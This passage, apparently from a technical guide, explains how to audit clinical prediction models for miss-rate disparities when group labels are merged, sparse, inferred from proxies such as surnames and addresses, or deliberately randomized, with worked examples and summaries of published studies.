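Here, s is the group's share of patients with the outcome, which may differ from its share of all patients. An auditor with merged data does not know s either, but the hospital can supply it as a single count without releasing anyone's group label. The same formula works for false-alarm rates if s is the group's share of patients without the outcome. It does not work for the AUC, which also depends on how patients in one group rank against patients in the other.

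### Ages of 90 and over

*Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older* compared five scores that hospitals use to spot patients who may deteriorate. The AUC of four scores fell with age, most steeply above 90. The fifth, the Rapid Emergency Medicine Score, had a lower AUC overall, but its AUC rose with age and was the highest of the five above 94. An auditor whose data put everyone over 89 in one category could see a low AUC for that group but couldn't see that the best choice of score changes at 94.

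As the Boston sepsis results showed, a low AUC doesn't necessarily mean a high miss rate. To learn the miss rate at 95 and over, an auditor needs those patients' ages. Suppose that 100 patients aged 90 or over have the outcome, 20 of them are 95 or older, and the model misses 30 of the 100. It could have missed anywhere from none to all of those 20, so the miss rate for the 80 patients aged 90 to 94 could be anywhere from 12.5% to 37.5%.

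Researchers also merge age groups by choice. *Development and External Validation of the International Early Warning Score* reports results for patients aged 18 to 65, 66 to 80 and over 80. Its oldest group combines patients in their eighties with those over 90, for whom the later comparison found the steepest decline.

### Rural patients within a state

A state code gives rural and urban patients in the same state the same value, so it can hide differences in how well a model works for them. In *Predicting COVID-19–Related Health Care Resource Utilization Across a Statewide Patient Population*, the model for the first week had a significantly higher miss rate for rural patients than for urban ones, although its AUC and false-alarm rate did not differ significantly between them. The developers could find this only because they knew where patients lived within the state. *Validation of a prediction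 model for postpartum hospital use in geographic contexts* found that a model for women who had recently given birth ranked rural patients by risk slightly less well.

How much a statewide miss rate reveals about rural patients depends on their share of the patients with the outcome. If a model misses 20% of all patients with the outcome and rural patients make up 70% of that group, the rural miss rate can't exceed 29%. If rural patients make up 15%, their miss rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. A hospital that can't release ZIP codes could ask its privacy expert to approve a yes-or-no column for rural residence, which would let auditors calculate the rural miss rate while revealing much less about each patient's address.

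### Small ethnic groups inside broad ones

The best evidence on merged ethnic groups comes from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV data, where patients could choose a broad category such as "Asian" or a narrower one such as "Asian - Chinese". *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) uses 418,000 emergency visits to compare four broad groups with the 26 narrower groups inside them.

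For predictions of hospital admission, every broad group contained at least one narrower group whose miss rate differed significantly from the broad group's. For predictions of death or a transfer to intensive care, only the White group did. In 9 of the 12 combinations of three outcomes and four performance measures, performance varied more between the narrower groups within a broad group than between the broad groups themselves. Small groups have noisier rates, which could produce this result by chance, but the result was the same when the researchers cut the broad groups to a similar average size.

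For example, the hospital's coding scheme places Brazilian patients in the White group. Doctors admitted them less often than White patients as a whole, and the admission model gave them lower scores, which led to more misses and fewer false alarms. They made only 1,466 of the about 244,000 visits by White patients, or 0.6%. Because their share is so small, almost any miss rate for White patients as a whole would be consistent with a Brazilian miss rate anywhere from 0 to 100%.

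These results show that equal miss rates across broad racial groups are weak evidence of equal miss rates within them. The results come from one hospital, so Brazilian patients may not fare badly elsewhere.

An "Other" category can be even harder to interpret because its members may have little in common. Analysts often exclude small groups or merge them into such a category, as Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) note in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. Sometimes the hospital has no finer detail to release. The record contained only the broad category for 92% of the Boston visits by White patients and 39% of those by Asian patients.

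### Why checks by race and by sex can both pass

An audit can also merge groups by examining one field at a time. Suppose 400 patients have the outcome, with 100 in each combination of race and sex, and the model misses these numbers:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| White | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Both races | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

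A model can miss 20% of cases in each race and each sex, yet miss cases among Black women three times as often as among Black men. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party. In the paper's more extreme example, a model gives a positive result to every Black man and every White woman, and to nobody else. Half of each race and half of each sex then get a positive result, but no Black women do.

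If a data holder publishes one table by race and another by sex, the auditor sees only the totals in the last row and column. In this example, those totals are consistent with any miss rate for Black women from 0 to 40%. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (Molina and Loiseau, 2022) derives limits of this kind for the general case. The data holder can avoid the problem by releasing the combined table, but its cells are smaller and more likely to fall below a minimum count.

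An auditor can't demand equal error rates in every conceivable group, because any imperfect model fails the group made up of exactly the patients it gets wrong, as Kearns and colleagues point out. They also proved that searching a large family of groups for a disparity can be computationally hard. Clinical audits rarely reach that limit, because they use few demographic fields and run short of patients first. Herlihy and colleagues combined race, age and sex into just 32 groups, but in a sample of 5,000 patients with diabetes, eight of these groups had fewer than ten members. Of the sample's 2,689 women, 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic.

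A large gap between combined groups can also arise by chance. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) examined a model that predicts stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. The gap in true-positive rates, which equals the gap in miss rates, was 1.8 percentage points by race, 3.2 by sex and 9.4 across the four combinations of race and sex. But the study estimated that assigning people to the four groups at random would produce gaps of similar size. Splitting patients into more groups tends to widen the largest gap even if the model treats everyone alike, because each group is smaller and there are more pairs to compare. The 9.4-point gap is therefore weak evidence of a disparity, though the groups may still fare differently.

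### When the label is available but the patients are few

Restoring a label solves the problem of a hidden group, but not that of a small one. If n patients in a group have the outcome and the miss rate is p, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a miss rate of 30%, the margin of error is about 6 points with 200 patients and about 20 points with 20, and halving it takes four times as many patients. An auditor who obtains a detailed ethnic label and finds 6 misses among 20 patients can say only that the true rate is probably between 10% and 50%. If the broad group's rate is 14%, the auditor can't conclude from this range that the smaller group fares worse.

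*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) tested how often an audit would detect a known gap. In its simulated data, a model correctly flagged 85% of the patients with the outcome in a large group and 70% in some of the smaller ones. The audit detected this 15-point gap about 9% of the time when the smaller group had 5 patients with the outcome, and about 95% of the time when it had 120. It also reported a gap in about 7% of the groups that had none, so with only 5 such patients, a real gap was hardly more likely to produce a finding than no gap.

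The usual formula can also give false confidence. If a model misses none of 5 patients, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the true rate were certain to be 0. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) switches to a Bayesian calculation when any of the counts being compared is below 30. The calculation starts by assuming that every rate is equally likely, then updates this with the data. For 0 misses out of 5, it gives a range of 0.4% to 46%, which reflects the uncertainty of such a small sample much better.

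Ferrara and colleagues also calculated how extreme a small group's results must be to count as evidence. If 30% of the whole population gets an unfavorable result, the test detects a disadvantage only when at least 6 people in a group of 10 get one. If 50% of the population does, at least 9 of the 10 must. Their calculation is for decisions rather than missed patients, but the method extends to other error measures.

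Requiring statistical significance therefore protects large groups better than small ones. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) explains that measures combining the raw rates of many tiny groups become meaningless, while measures that ignore uncertain gaps can lower the standard of fairness for those groups. An auditor can partly avoid both problems by publishing the rate, the number of patients and the range for each group, and by calling a result inconclusive when the range is wide. *KAISEN*, whose experiments appear in a later section, notes that an audit that finds no disparity may have tested the wrong fields or had too few patients.

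### Pooling years or hospitals

The simplest way to get more patients is to combine several years. A hospital with 20 relevant patients a year would need ten years to reach 200. Combining years assumes that the model, its threshold, the outcome definition and patient care stay much the same. If they change, the pooled rate can hide differences between years, just as a merged group's rate can hide differences between the groups in it. If each year had the same number of patients, a model that missed 10% of a group's patients for nine years and 60% in the tenth would have a pooled miss rate of 15%.

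Pooling hospitals carries a similar risk. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* applied a model from a hospital network's main site to two smaller ones. The model ranked patients almost as well at the smaller sites, but its predicted risks were less accurate. A pooled audit could miss this drop in accuracy because the main site has so many patients.

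Pooling data across hospitals can also create a disparity that no single hospital has. Suppose a model misses 10% of patients in both groups at one hospital and 30% of both at another. If 80% of group A's patients go to the first hospital and 80% of group B's go to the second, the pooled miss rates are 14% and 26%. The 12-point gap matters to the patients in group B, but the remedy is to improve the model at the second hospital. An auditor therefore needs to know which hospital each patient attended, and privacy rules may suppress that information too.

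Training on more data does not remove the disparities either. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* found that combining hospitals by region improved the models' AUC in other regions, but miss-rate disparities remained, with a median of 4 points.

### Borrowing information from similar groups

Hierarchical models estimate the rates of all groups together, so that a small group's estimate draws on data from the others. One of the simplest versions, called empirical Bayes, pulls each group's observed rate toward the average. The pull is stronger when the group is small:

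estimate = average + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (observed rate − average)

Here σ is the standard error of the group's observed rate, and τ is how much true rates typically differ between groups. Suppose the average miss rate is 14%, a group's observed rate is 30%, and τ is 5 points. With 200 patients, σ is about 3 points and the estimate is about 25%. With 20 patients, σ is about 10 points and the estimate is about 17%. Across many groups, such estimates are closer on average to the true rates than the observed rates are. But if this group's true rate is 30%, the estimate based on 20 patients puts it only about 3 points above average, when it is actually 16 points above.

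Herlihy and colleagues use a regression that shares information between groups with common characteristics, so the estimate for older Hispanic women also draws on results for other women, other older patients and other Hispanic patients. A penalty controls how much the estimates may differ between groups. With no penalty, the method returns each group's observed rate, and with a very large one it gives every group the same rate. In tests on hospital readmissions, the method was much more accurate than separate estimates when groups had 25 or fewer patients. Its 95% ranges were up to 20% narrower, about the same gain as having 50% more patients. But the ranges for miss rates were still so wide that Herlihy and colleagues called the comparison inconclusive and warned against reading it as proof of equality.

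In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) estimate how a model's scores are distributed in each group and calculate error rates from those distributions. They found that this was more accurate for small groups than calculating error rates from each group's own results alone. When Herlihy and colleagues tested the method, however, its uncertainty ranges were too narrow and missed the true value too often. Miller and colleagues recommend checking the estimated distributions against held-out data, and using each group's own results if no version fits well.

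All these methods assume that a small group resembles the groups whose data they borrow. That assumption does not hold in the table of race and sex above. A regression with separate effects for race and sex, but none for their combination, would estimate a 20% miss rate for Black women instead of 30%. Adding an effect for the combination can correct this, but only if the data include enough Black women. The auditor also still needs everyone's group label.

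### Estimating missing outcomes

Sometimes an auditor knows the groups of many patients but the outcomes of only a few, because a clinician has to read each chart to establish the diagnosis. Semi-supervised estimation uses the charts that clinicians have read to estimate the outcomes of the other patients, but it can't fill in missing group labels.

Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, applied this to a model that identifies depression from hospital discharge summaries. Clinicians had read the charts of 416 patients, and another 26,925 had no confirmed diagnosis. Within each group, the researchers used the 416 to learn how the probability of depression depends on the model's score and other facts about the patient. They then estimated this probability for every other patient and calculated error rates from the estimates. Suppose four patients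 have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model flags the first two. The expected number with depression is 2.0, and the two unflagged patients account for 0.5 of it, so the estimated miss rate is 25%.

The method reduced the variance of the estimated disparities by up to 64%, enough to shrink a margin of error from 10 points to 6. The estimated difference in accuracy between White and non-White patients was 9 points, with a 95% range of 0.5 to 17.4 points. The 416 charts alone gave nearly the same difference, but with a range that included zero.

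This method requires the hospital to choose charts at random and to have enough of them from every group. If clinicians mostly read the charts of patients they already suspected of having depression, the estimates could be wrong. With random selection and enough charts, the estimated disparity approaches the true one even if the formula for depression is imperfect. However, the gain in precision is certain only if the formula is right. The method adds little when every record already contains the outcome, as with readmission.

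Gao and Gronsbell also had to merge all non-White patients into one group. If this group's share of the 416 charts matched its share of all patients, only about 20 of its members had confirmed depression. Splitting the group into Black, Hispanic and Asian patients would have left a handful of confirmed cases in each.

For groups that remain too small, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating the question as unresolved and looking for a different kind of evidence, such as which inputs the model uses and how staff act on its results. An auditor might find, for example, that a model relies on the number of past hospital visits and would therefore understate risk for people who have had trouble getting care. That would be reason to investigate even if only six patients in the group had the outcome.

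## What can be proved when groups are inferred from proxies

A proxy is an observed variable, such as surname or neighborhood, that gives some information about a missing group label. An auditor who relies on proxies usually has one file with the model's predictions, the patients' outcomes and the proxies, and a second file with proxies and group labels. Neither file links group labels to predictions or outcomes. A common example of the second file is a census table that shows what share of a neighborhood's residents belong to each race.

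In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) found that when the auditor can't match these two files person by person, the files together are usually equally consistent with many different disparities, even with unlimited data.

### Two neighborhoods

Suppose that the 1,000 patients in the earlier example live in two neighborhoods, Northside and Southside:

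| | Patients with the outcome | In group A | In group B | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | 760 | 720 | 40 | 84 |
| Southside | 240 | 80 | 160 | 56 |
| Both | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 140 |

The outcome file gives the number of patients missed in each neighborhood, and the group file gives the numbers in A and B. Neither file shows how many of the missed patients were in B. The auditor wants four counts for each neighborhood (missed and flagged patients in A, and the same in B), but the totals give only three independent facts about them, so one count can still vary.

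Each row of the next table agrees with everything in both files:

| B's misses in Northside | B's misses in Southside | B's miss rate | A's miss rate | Disparity (B minus A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 17.5% | −17.5 points |
| 4 | 37 | 20.5% | 12.4% | 8.1 points |
| 12 | 48 | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| 40 | 56 | 48% | 5.5% | 42.5 points |

The third row is the truth in this example, but the auditor cannot know that. Statisticians call a quantity unidentifiable when, as here, no amount of data can narrow it to a single value.

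The Fréchet-Hoeffding inequalities, which also gave the limits for a merged group, apply here to each neighborhood separately. If a neighborhood has n patients with the outcome, of whom m were missed and b are in group B, then

max(0, m + b − n) ≤ missed patients in B ≤ min(m, b)

In Northside, the model could have missed from 0 to 40 of B's patients, because B has only 40 patients there. In Southside, it could have missed from 0 to 56, because it missed only 56 patients there in total. The model therefore missed between 0 and 96 of B's 200 patients, a miss rate between 0 and 48%. Without the neighborhoods, the upper limit was 70%. The proxy rules out the most extreme disparities, but the auditor still can't tell which group the model serves worse.

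Kallus and colleagues prove that these bounds are as tight as the two files allow. Any method that reports a narrower range, or a single figure, must use an extra assumption or extra data. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025), for example, averages over all the possibilities that fit the available files, and in its tests the average came close to the true value. But averaging assumes that the possibilities are a fair sample of what could be true, and nothing in the files supports that assumption. In this example, the middle of the range is 12.5 points, well short of 20.

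### When the files give a single answer

The disparity is identifiable if the proxy perfectly predicts either group membership or both the outcome and the model's prediction. In the first case, if everyone in Northside belonged to A and everyone in Southside to B, each neighborhood's miss rate would be a group's miss rate. An auditor is unlikely to find a proxy of the second kind.

A nearly perfect proxy gives narrow bounds. Suppose Northside had 800 patients with the outcome, only 4 of them in B, and Southside had 200, all but 4 of them in B. If the model missed 81 patients in Northside and 59 in Southside, at least 55 of the Southside misses must have been in B, because only 4 patients there belong to A. B's miss rate would then lie between 27.5% and 31.5%, and the disparity between about 17 and 22 percentage points. An auditor can therefore prove more from addresses when the area is more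 segregated.

The other situation is conditional independence, which means that among patients with the same proxy value, the group says nothing more about the outcome or the model's prediction. In the example, it would require A and B patients from the same neighborhood to have the same miss rate. The auditor could then give each patient the neighborhood's rate, which is 11.1% in Northside and 23.3% in Southside, and average these by group:

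B: (40 × 11.1% + 160 × 23.3%) / 200 = 20.9%

A: (720 × 11.1% + 80 × 23.3%) / 800 = 12.3%

The estimated disparity is 8.6 points, less than half the true 20. The assumption fails here because the model misses 30% of B and 10% of A in each neighborhood. Averaging by neighborhood captures only the part of the disparity that comes from the two groups living in different places and omits the part between neighbors.

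An auditor has no reason to expect neighbors to have equal miss rates in clinical data. The diabetes model described earlier underestimated risk for racial minorities even when their inputs were the same as other patients', and living on the same street would not correct that. The auditor also can't use these two files to test the assumption of equal miss rates, because the rows of the second table are consistent with both files whether or not the assumption holds.

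### Residents are not patients

The group file in the example was unusually helpful because it counted patients with the outcome. Census tables count residents, most of whom never have the outcome, so they give wider bounds on miss rates.

Suppose that one patient in ten has the outcome, so the hospital has 7,600 patients in all from Northside and 2,400 from Southside. Suppose also that each group's share of these patients matches its share of residents, which for B is 5.3% in Northside and 66.7% in Southside. B then has 400 patients from Northside and 1,600 from Southside. If all 140 misses were in B and no other patient in B had the outcome, B's miss rate would be 100%. B could also have none of the misses. The auditor's range for B's miss rate therefore widens from 0–48% to 0–100%.

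The hospital can fix this by counting the patients with the outcome in each group and neighborhood. The smallest count in the example is 40, which would meet a minimum of 11. With smaller neighborhoods, which usually make better proxies, many counts would fall below 11.

Even the assumption about shares may be wrong, because a hospital's patients can differ from their neighbors in race as well as in health.

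### The warfarin study

Kallus and colleagues tested their bounds on a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The correct dose varies greatly between patients, and a wrong dose can do serious harm. The researchers used records of 4,891 White, Black and Asian patients whose doctors had found the best dose for them by adjusting it over several weeks. They fitted a linear regression to predict that dose, and recommended a high dose if the prediction was above 35 milligrams a week. They counted a miss when a patient needed a high dose but the model recommended a low one.

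The records included race, but the researchers treated them as if they did not. They split the patients at random into two halves, using one as the outcome file and the other as the group file. As with a census table, the group file gave each race's share of patients with a given proxy value, but not its share of those who needed a high dose. The proxies were variants of two genes, CYP2C9 and VKORC1, and the patient's current medications. The variants are related to both race and the dose a patient needs.

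| Comparison | Genetic variants only | Variants and medications |
|---|---|---|
| Asian patients and all others | More misses among Asian patients | More misses among Asian patients |
| Black patients and all others | Direction unclear | Fewer misses among Black patients |
| White and Asian patients | More misses among Asian patients | More misses among Asian patients, by a clearly significant amount |
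| White and Black patients | Direction unclear | Direction unclear |

With medications as the only proxy, the direction of the disparity was unclear when either Black or White patients were compared with all others. The results for Black patients are compatible because "all others" includes Asian patients, whom the model missed more often, so Black patients can do better than that mixed group without doing better than White patients.

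This is good evidence that bounds can detect a real disparity in a clinical model without anyone's race and without assuming independence. However, the conditions were unusually favorable, because the group file came from the same study population as the outcome file and the proxies were exceptionally strong. A hospital that withholds patients' race from an auditor is unlikely to release their genetic variants, which are more sensitive.

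The same researchers could prove much less with ordinary proxies. They compared approval rates by race in 14,903 mortgage applications, using the applicant's county, income or both as the proxy. Every range they obtained for the disparity included both the true value and zero. Using income as well as county added almost no information. They could narrow the range for income by assuming that racial proportions are similar at similar incomes, both among approved applicants and among refused ones. That assumption may be reasonable, but the two files are not enough to confirm it.

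### How BISG turns a name and an address into probabilities

Auditors in the United States often combine surname and address through BISG, short for Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It uses census tables to find how common the surname is in each race and how each race is spread across neighborhoods. For a person with surname s and address g, the probability of race r is

P(r | s, g) = P(s | r) × P(g | r) × P(r) / (the sum of the same product over all races)

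Suppose 80% of a population is in group A and 20% is in group B. A certain surname belongs to 0.1% of A and 0.5% of B, and 0.5% of A and 2% of B live in a certain neighborhood. Multiplying each group's population share by its surname and neighborhood rates gives 0.8 × 0.001 × 0.005, or 4 in a million, for A and 0.2 × 0.005 × 0.02, or 20 in a million, for B. The probability that a person with this surname and address belongs to B is therefore 20/24, or 83%, compared with 56% from the surname alone and 50% from the address alone.

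*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) sets out the two assumptions behind this formula. The census tables must describe the population in question accurately, and surname and address must be unrelated within each race. Neither assumption is exactly true. The census undercounts some minorities, goes out of date as people move, and contains deliberate noise of the kind the next section covers. Surname and address are related within broad racial groups. For example, an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States.

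In practice, the probabilities are often well calibrated despite this, so about 83% of the people given a probability of 83% belong to the group. A later section examines how well they perform in health records. An audit of miss rates requires calibration among patients with the outcome, which is harder to achieve than calibration among all residents. If B patients get sepsis more often than A patients with the same names and addresses, census-based probabilities of belonging to B will be too low among patients with sepsis.

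BIFSG adds the first name, which especially helps identify Black people. McCartan and colleagues caution that this may make the probabilities less well calibrated, because first-name data come from outside the census. For places without tables of surnames by race, *ℓBISG* (2026) uses lists of names associated with each group. The method performed as well as standard BISG on voter files from Florida and North Carolina, and the paper also applies it to religious sects in Lebanon.

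Under Safe Harbor, the hospital would have to calculate any of these probabilities before it removes names and addresses.

### Assigning a race or weighting by probability

An auditor can use patients' group probabilities in two common ways. Thresholding assigns a patient to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a cutoff, and drops patients whose probabilities are all at or below the cutoff. Weighting keeps every patient and counts one with an 83% probability of being in B as 0.83 of a patient in B and 0.17 of a patient in A. The neighborhood averages above are weighted estimates.

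Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, showed that either method can be badly wrong even if every probability is correct. They invented two lending examples, each with a richer neighborhood that is 70% advantaged group and a poorer one that is 30%. In one, the lender approves everyone in the richer neighborhood and nobody in the poorer one. In the other, the lender approves more people in the richer neighborhood but favors the disadvantaged group within each. The table compares these with the 1,000 patients, using a cutoff of 50%:

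| Example | True gap | Thresholding | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed patients in Northside and Southside | 20 points | 12.3 points | 8.6 points |
| Loans that depend only on the neighborhood | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Loans that favor the disadvantaged group within each neighborhood | 10 points | 46 points | 18.4 points |

Thresholding labels everyone in Southside as B, including 80 patients who are in A. These patients have a lower miss rate, so they pull B's estimated rate down from 30% to 23.3%. In the lending examples, thresholding has the opposite effect because the neighborhood itself strongly influences approval. It exaggerates the gap by counting approved members of the disadvantaged group in the richer neighborhood as members of the advantaged group.

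The error in weighting is easier to predict. With enough data, the estimate for group B differs from the truth by

−E[Cov(miss, membership of B | proxy)] / P(B)

The covariance is positive if, among patients with the same proxy value, those in B are missed more often. In the two neighborhoods, the formula gives −9.1 points, so weighting estimates B's miss rate as 20.9% instead of 30%. Weighting therefore understates a disparity if the gap between groups within a neighborhood runs in the same direction as the overall disparity, and overstates it if that gap runs the other way, as in the last row of the table. Weighting is correct in the middle row because the model treats neighbors identically there.

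Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on about 17 million real mortgage applications that included self-reported race, using only the racial makeup of each applicant's census tract as a proxy. Thresholding overstated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. Raising the cutoff from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants excluded by thresholding from 6.5% to 63% and worsened the overstatement. The lower cutoff did better only because two errors happened to offset each other more closely, so this result is not a reason to prefer it elsewhere.

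An auditor can sometimes satisfy the independence assumption by including every model input among the proxies. Patients with the same proxy values then get the same prediction, whatever their race. Chen and colleagues note that this approach applies naturally to decisions made by an algorithm. To use it on a sepsis model, however, the auditor would need to know the probability of each race given a patient's vital signs and laboratory results, among patients with sepsis. Census tables don't contain these probabilities, and estimating them would require clinical records that include race.

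### Bounds from the direction of the error

If weighting errs in a known direction, it can serve as one end of a range. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, developed this idea to find out whether the US tax agency, which does not record race, audits Black taxpayers more often than others. They paired the weighted estimate with a linear one, which is the slope of a regression of the result (here, whether a patient was missed) on the estimated probability of being in B. If D is the true disparity, Y the result, B membership of the group and b its estimated probability, then with enough data

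weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

linear estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The covariance in the weighted estimate is positive if members of B are missed more often than other patients with the same estimated probability of belonging to B. The covariance in the linear estimate is positive if, within a group, patients whose names and addresses suggest B are missed more often. The true disparity lies between the two estimates when both covariances are positive or both are negative, but the estimate that is the lower bound in one case is the upper bound in the other.

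In the two neighborhoods, the miss rate rises from 11.1% to 23.3% as B's share rises from 5.3% to 66.7%. The slope, 12.3/61.4, gives a linear estimate of 20 points, which equals the true gap because each group has the same miss rate in both neighborhoods. The range is then 8.6 to 20 points, much narrower than −17.5 to 42.5, and it shows that the model serves B worse.

The range depends on an assumption about the signs of the two covariances, and it can exclude the true disparity if that assumption is wrong. Suppose that Southside has a better clinic, which lowers the miss rate there by 5 points for both groups, to 5% for A and 25% for B. The true disparity is now 16.5 points, but the weighted estimate is 5.1 and the linear estimate is 11.9, so both are too low. The assumption fails here because Southside residents are more likely to belong to B but have lower miss rates within each group,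 which makes the second covariance negative while the first remains positive.

Elzayn and colleagues applied the method to about 148 million tax returns for 2014. They estimated that the audit rate was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points higher for Black taxpayers, or 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate for others. The bounds of Kallus and colleagues did not show even which group was audited more often. To check the signs of the two covariances, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records with self-reported race, and found both positive. This is much better support than most proxy audits have, although it comes from one state and only 47% of the records matched.

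### How BIRDiE uses surnames

McCartan and colleagues' method, BIRDiE, replaces the assumption about signs with one about surnames. It requires that surname be unrelated to the result among people of the same race in the same place with the same other recorded characteristics. Unlike weighting, it allows race itself to affect the result.

Suppose that in one neighborhood the model misses 12% of patients with a surname that carries a 10% probability of being in B, and 26% of patients with a surname that carries an 80% probability. If surnames matter only through the group, then

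0.9 × (A's miss rate) + 0.1 × (B's miss rate) = 12%

0.2 × (A's miss rate) + 0.8 × (B's miss rate) = 26%

The only solution is 10% for A and 30% for B. A real neighborhood has many more surnames than races, so there are more equations than unknowns, and no solution fits them all exactly because of chance variation. BIRDiE instead fits a Bayesian model that keeps every estimated rate between 0 and 100%. One version of the model also shares information between places that have few members of a group.

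The linear estimate for the two neighborhoods came from similar equations, but it required assuming that the neighborhood made no difference within a group. That assumption is poor in medicine because neighborhoods differ in their clinics and in how sick people are. BIRDiE avoids it by comparing surnames within a place.

McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on a million North Carolina voters whose race was known. They estimated how much more often Black voters than White voters registered as Democrats:

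| Method | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race (the true gap) | 54.6 points |
| Weighting | 24.1 points |
| Thresholding | 32.5 points |
| BIRDiE | 48.5 points |

All three methods used the same BISG probabilities, so most of weighting's error came from how it used them. More precise addresses helped only slightly. The result is strong evidence against simple weighting when a gap is large, but it is less informative about clinical audits, where gaps are usually smaller and groups contain fewer people.

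The surname assumption can also fail in medicine if staff treat patients differently because of their names, or if a surname indicates a smaller ethnic group with a different miss rate. The Boston emergency data described earlier contained such differences within broad groups. For example, Chinese and Indian surnames both indicate the census category "Asian". If a model works better for one group than the other, BIRDiE will incorrectly treat the difference between surnames as a difference between races.

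McCartan and colleagues suggest grouping surnames by likely country of origin and adding these groups to the model. If the estimate hardly changes, the auditor can be more confident in it, but not certain.

An auditor can estimate miss rates by applying BIRDiE to outcome and prediction together. Each patient falls into one of four categories, such as "had sepsis, no alert", and the method estimates how common each category is in each race. Dividing the share of patients with sepsis and no alert by the share with sepsis gives the miss rate for that race. This partly solves the problem with census tables, because the race probabilities need to be right for patients in general rather than for those with sepsis in particular. But within each race and place, surnames must then be unrelated to sepsis as well as to the alert.

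*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a version that uses only surnames, for cases where the addresses are the problem. It avoids errors caused by neighborhoods' effect on the result, but its estimates vary more from sample to sample.

### What a small labeled sample would add

The assumptions in this section all concern how race, proxies and results are related in the same people, so an auditor can test them only with records that contain all three. Even a small sample of such records is useful.

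Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, extended the signed bounds to true-positive and false-positive rates and tested them on models that predict who will vote. In each of six states, they had data on 150,000 voters and used the recorded race of only 1,500 to check the signs of the covariances. Their bounds were 3.8 times tighter on average than those of Kallus and colleagues, and almost always showed the direction of the disparity. Both methods' bounds contained the true value every time, allowing for sampling error.

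Auditors can also use a labeled sample to check whether the race probabilities are calibrated. If they are not, a simple linear correction can remove much of the resulting error.

The auditor could also ignore the proxies and calculate the disparity from the labeled patients alone. Suppose the hospital reveals which group each of 100 patients, chosen at random from the 1,000, belongs to. About 20 would be in B, and with typical results the 95% interval for the disparity would run from −1 to 41 points, as in the smaller study described earlier. The proxy bounds for all 1,000 patients ran from −17.5 to 42.5. The auditor therefore learns slightly more from the group labels of one patient in ten than from the neighborhoods of all the patients. However, the interval can miss the true disparity by chance, while the bounds must contain it if the counts are right.

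Using the labels to check signs could narrow the range further, to between 8.6 and 20 points before sampling error. But a sample of 100 would contain only about 14 missed patients, too few to establish either sign with much confidence. The 1,500 labels in the voting study were enough partly because voting is common. In the Boston sepsis data, where about 3% of hospitalizations involved sepsis, 1,500 labels chosen at random would include only about 49 sepsis cases. A hospital that can release only a limited number of labels for an audit of miss rates should therefore choose them at random from the patients who had the outcome.

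## What can be corrected when fields are jittered or randomized

A data holder who randomizes a field on purpose knows how often each value changes and can publish the rule. If the changes are also unrelated to the model's errors, an auditor can use the rule to estimate the true group totals from the noisy records, though not any one patient's true value. The errors in a proxy such as a surname follow no designed rule, so the auditor has to guess how they relate to the model's errors.

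### Flipping group labels and reversing the flips

Stanley Warner proposed randomized response in 1965 for surveys with sensitive questions. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) gives the example of asking people whether they have ever used illegal drugs. A random device sometimes changes the answer, so a recorded "yes" does not prove that the person has used drugs, but the researcher can still estimate how many people have.

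Suppose a hospital does the same with the group labels in the 1,000-patient example and flips each one with probability 0.2. On average, 160 of B's 200 patients keep their label and 160 of A's 800 patients become B. The auditor receives this table:

| Released label | Patients with the outcome | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 680 | 76 | 11.2% |
| B | 320 | 64 | 20% |
| Both | 1,000 | 140 | 14% |

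Half of the patients labeled B are really in A, which lowers B's measured miss rate from 30% to 20%. The apparent disparity shrinks from 20 percentage points to under 9.

The auditor can reverse this because 20% of all the patients would carry the label B even if nobody belonged to B, and each true member of B adds another 0.6 on average. The same holds for the missed patients:

Patients in B = (320 − 0.2 × 1,000) / 0.6 = 200

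Missed patients in B = (64 − 0.2 × 140) / 0.6 = 60

This restores B's miss rate of 30%, and subtracting from the totals gives 80 out of 800 for A.

*Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) extends the method to any number of groups, with one equation for each, and to other measures such as the false-alarm rate. The noise may depend on the patient's true group label but on no other patient characteristic, and the model must not use the noisy label as an input.

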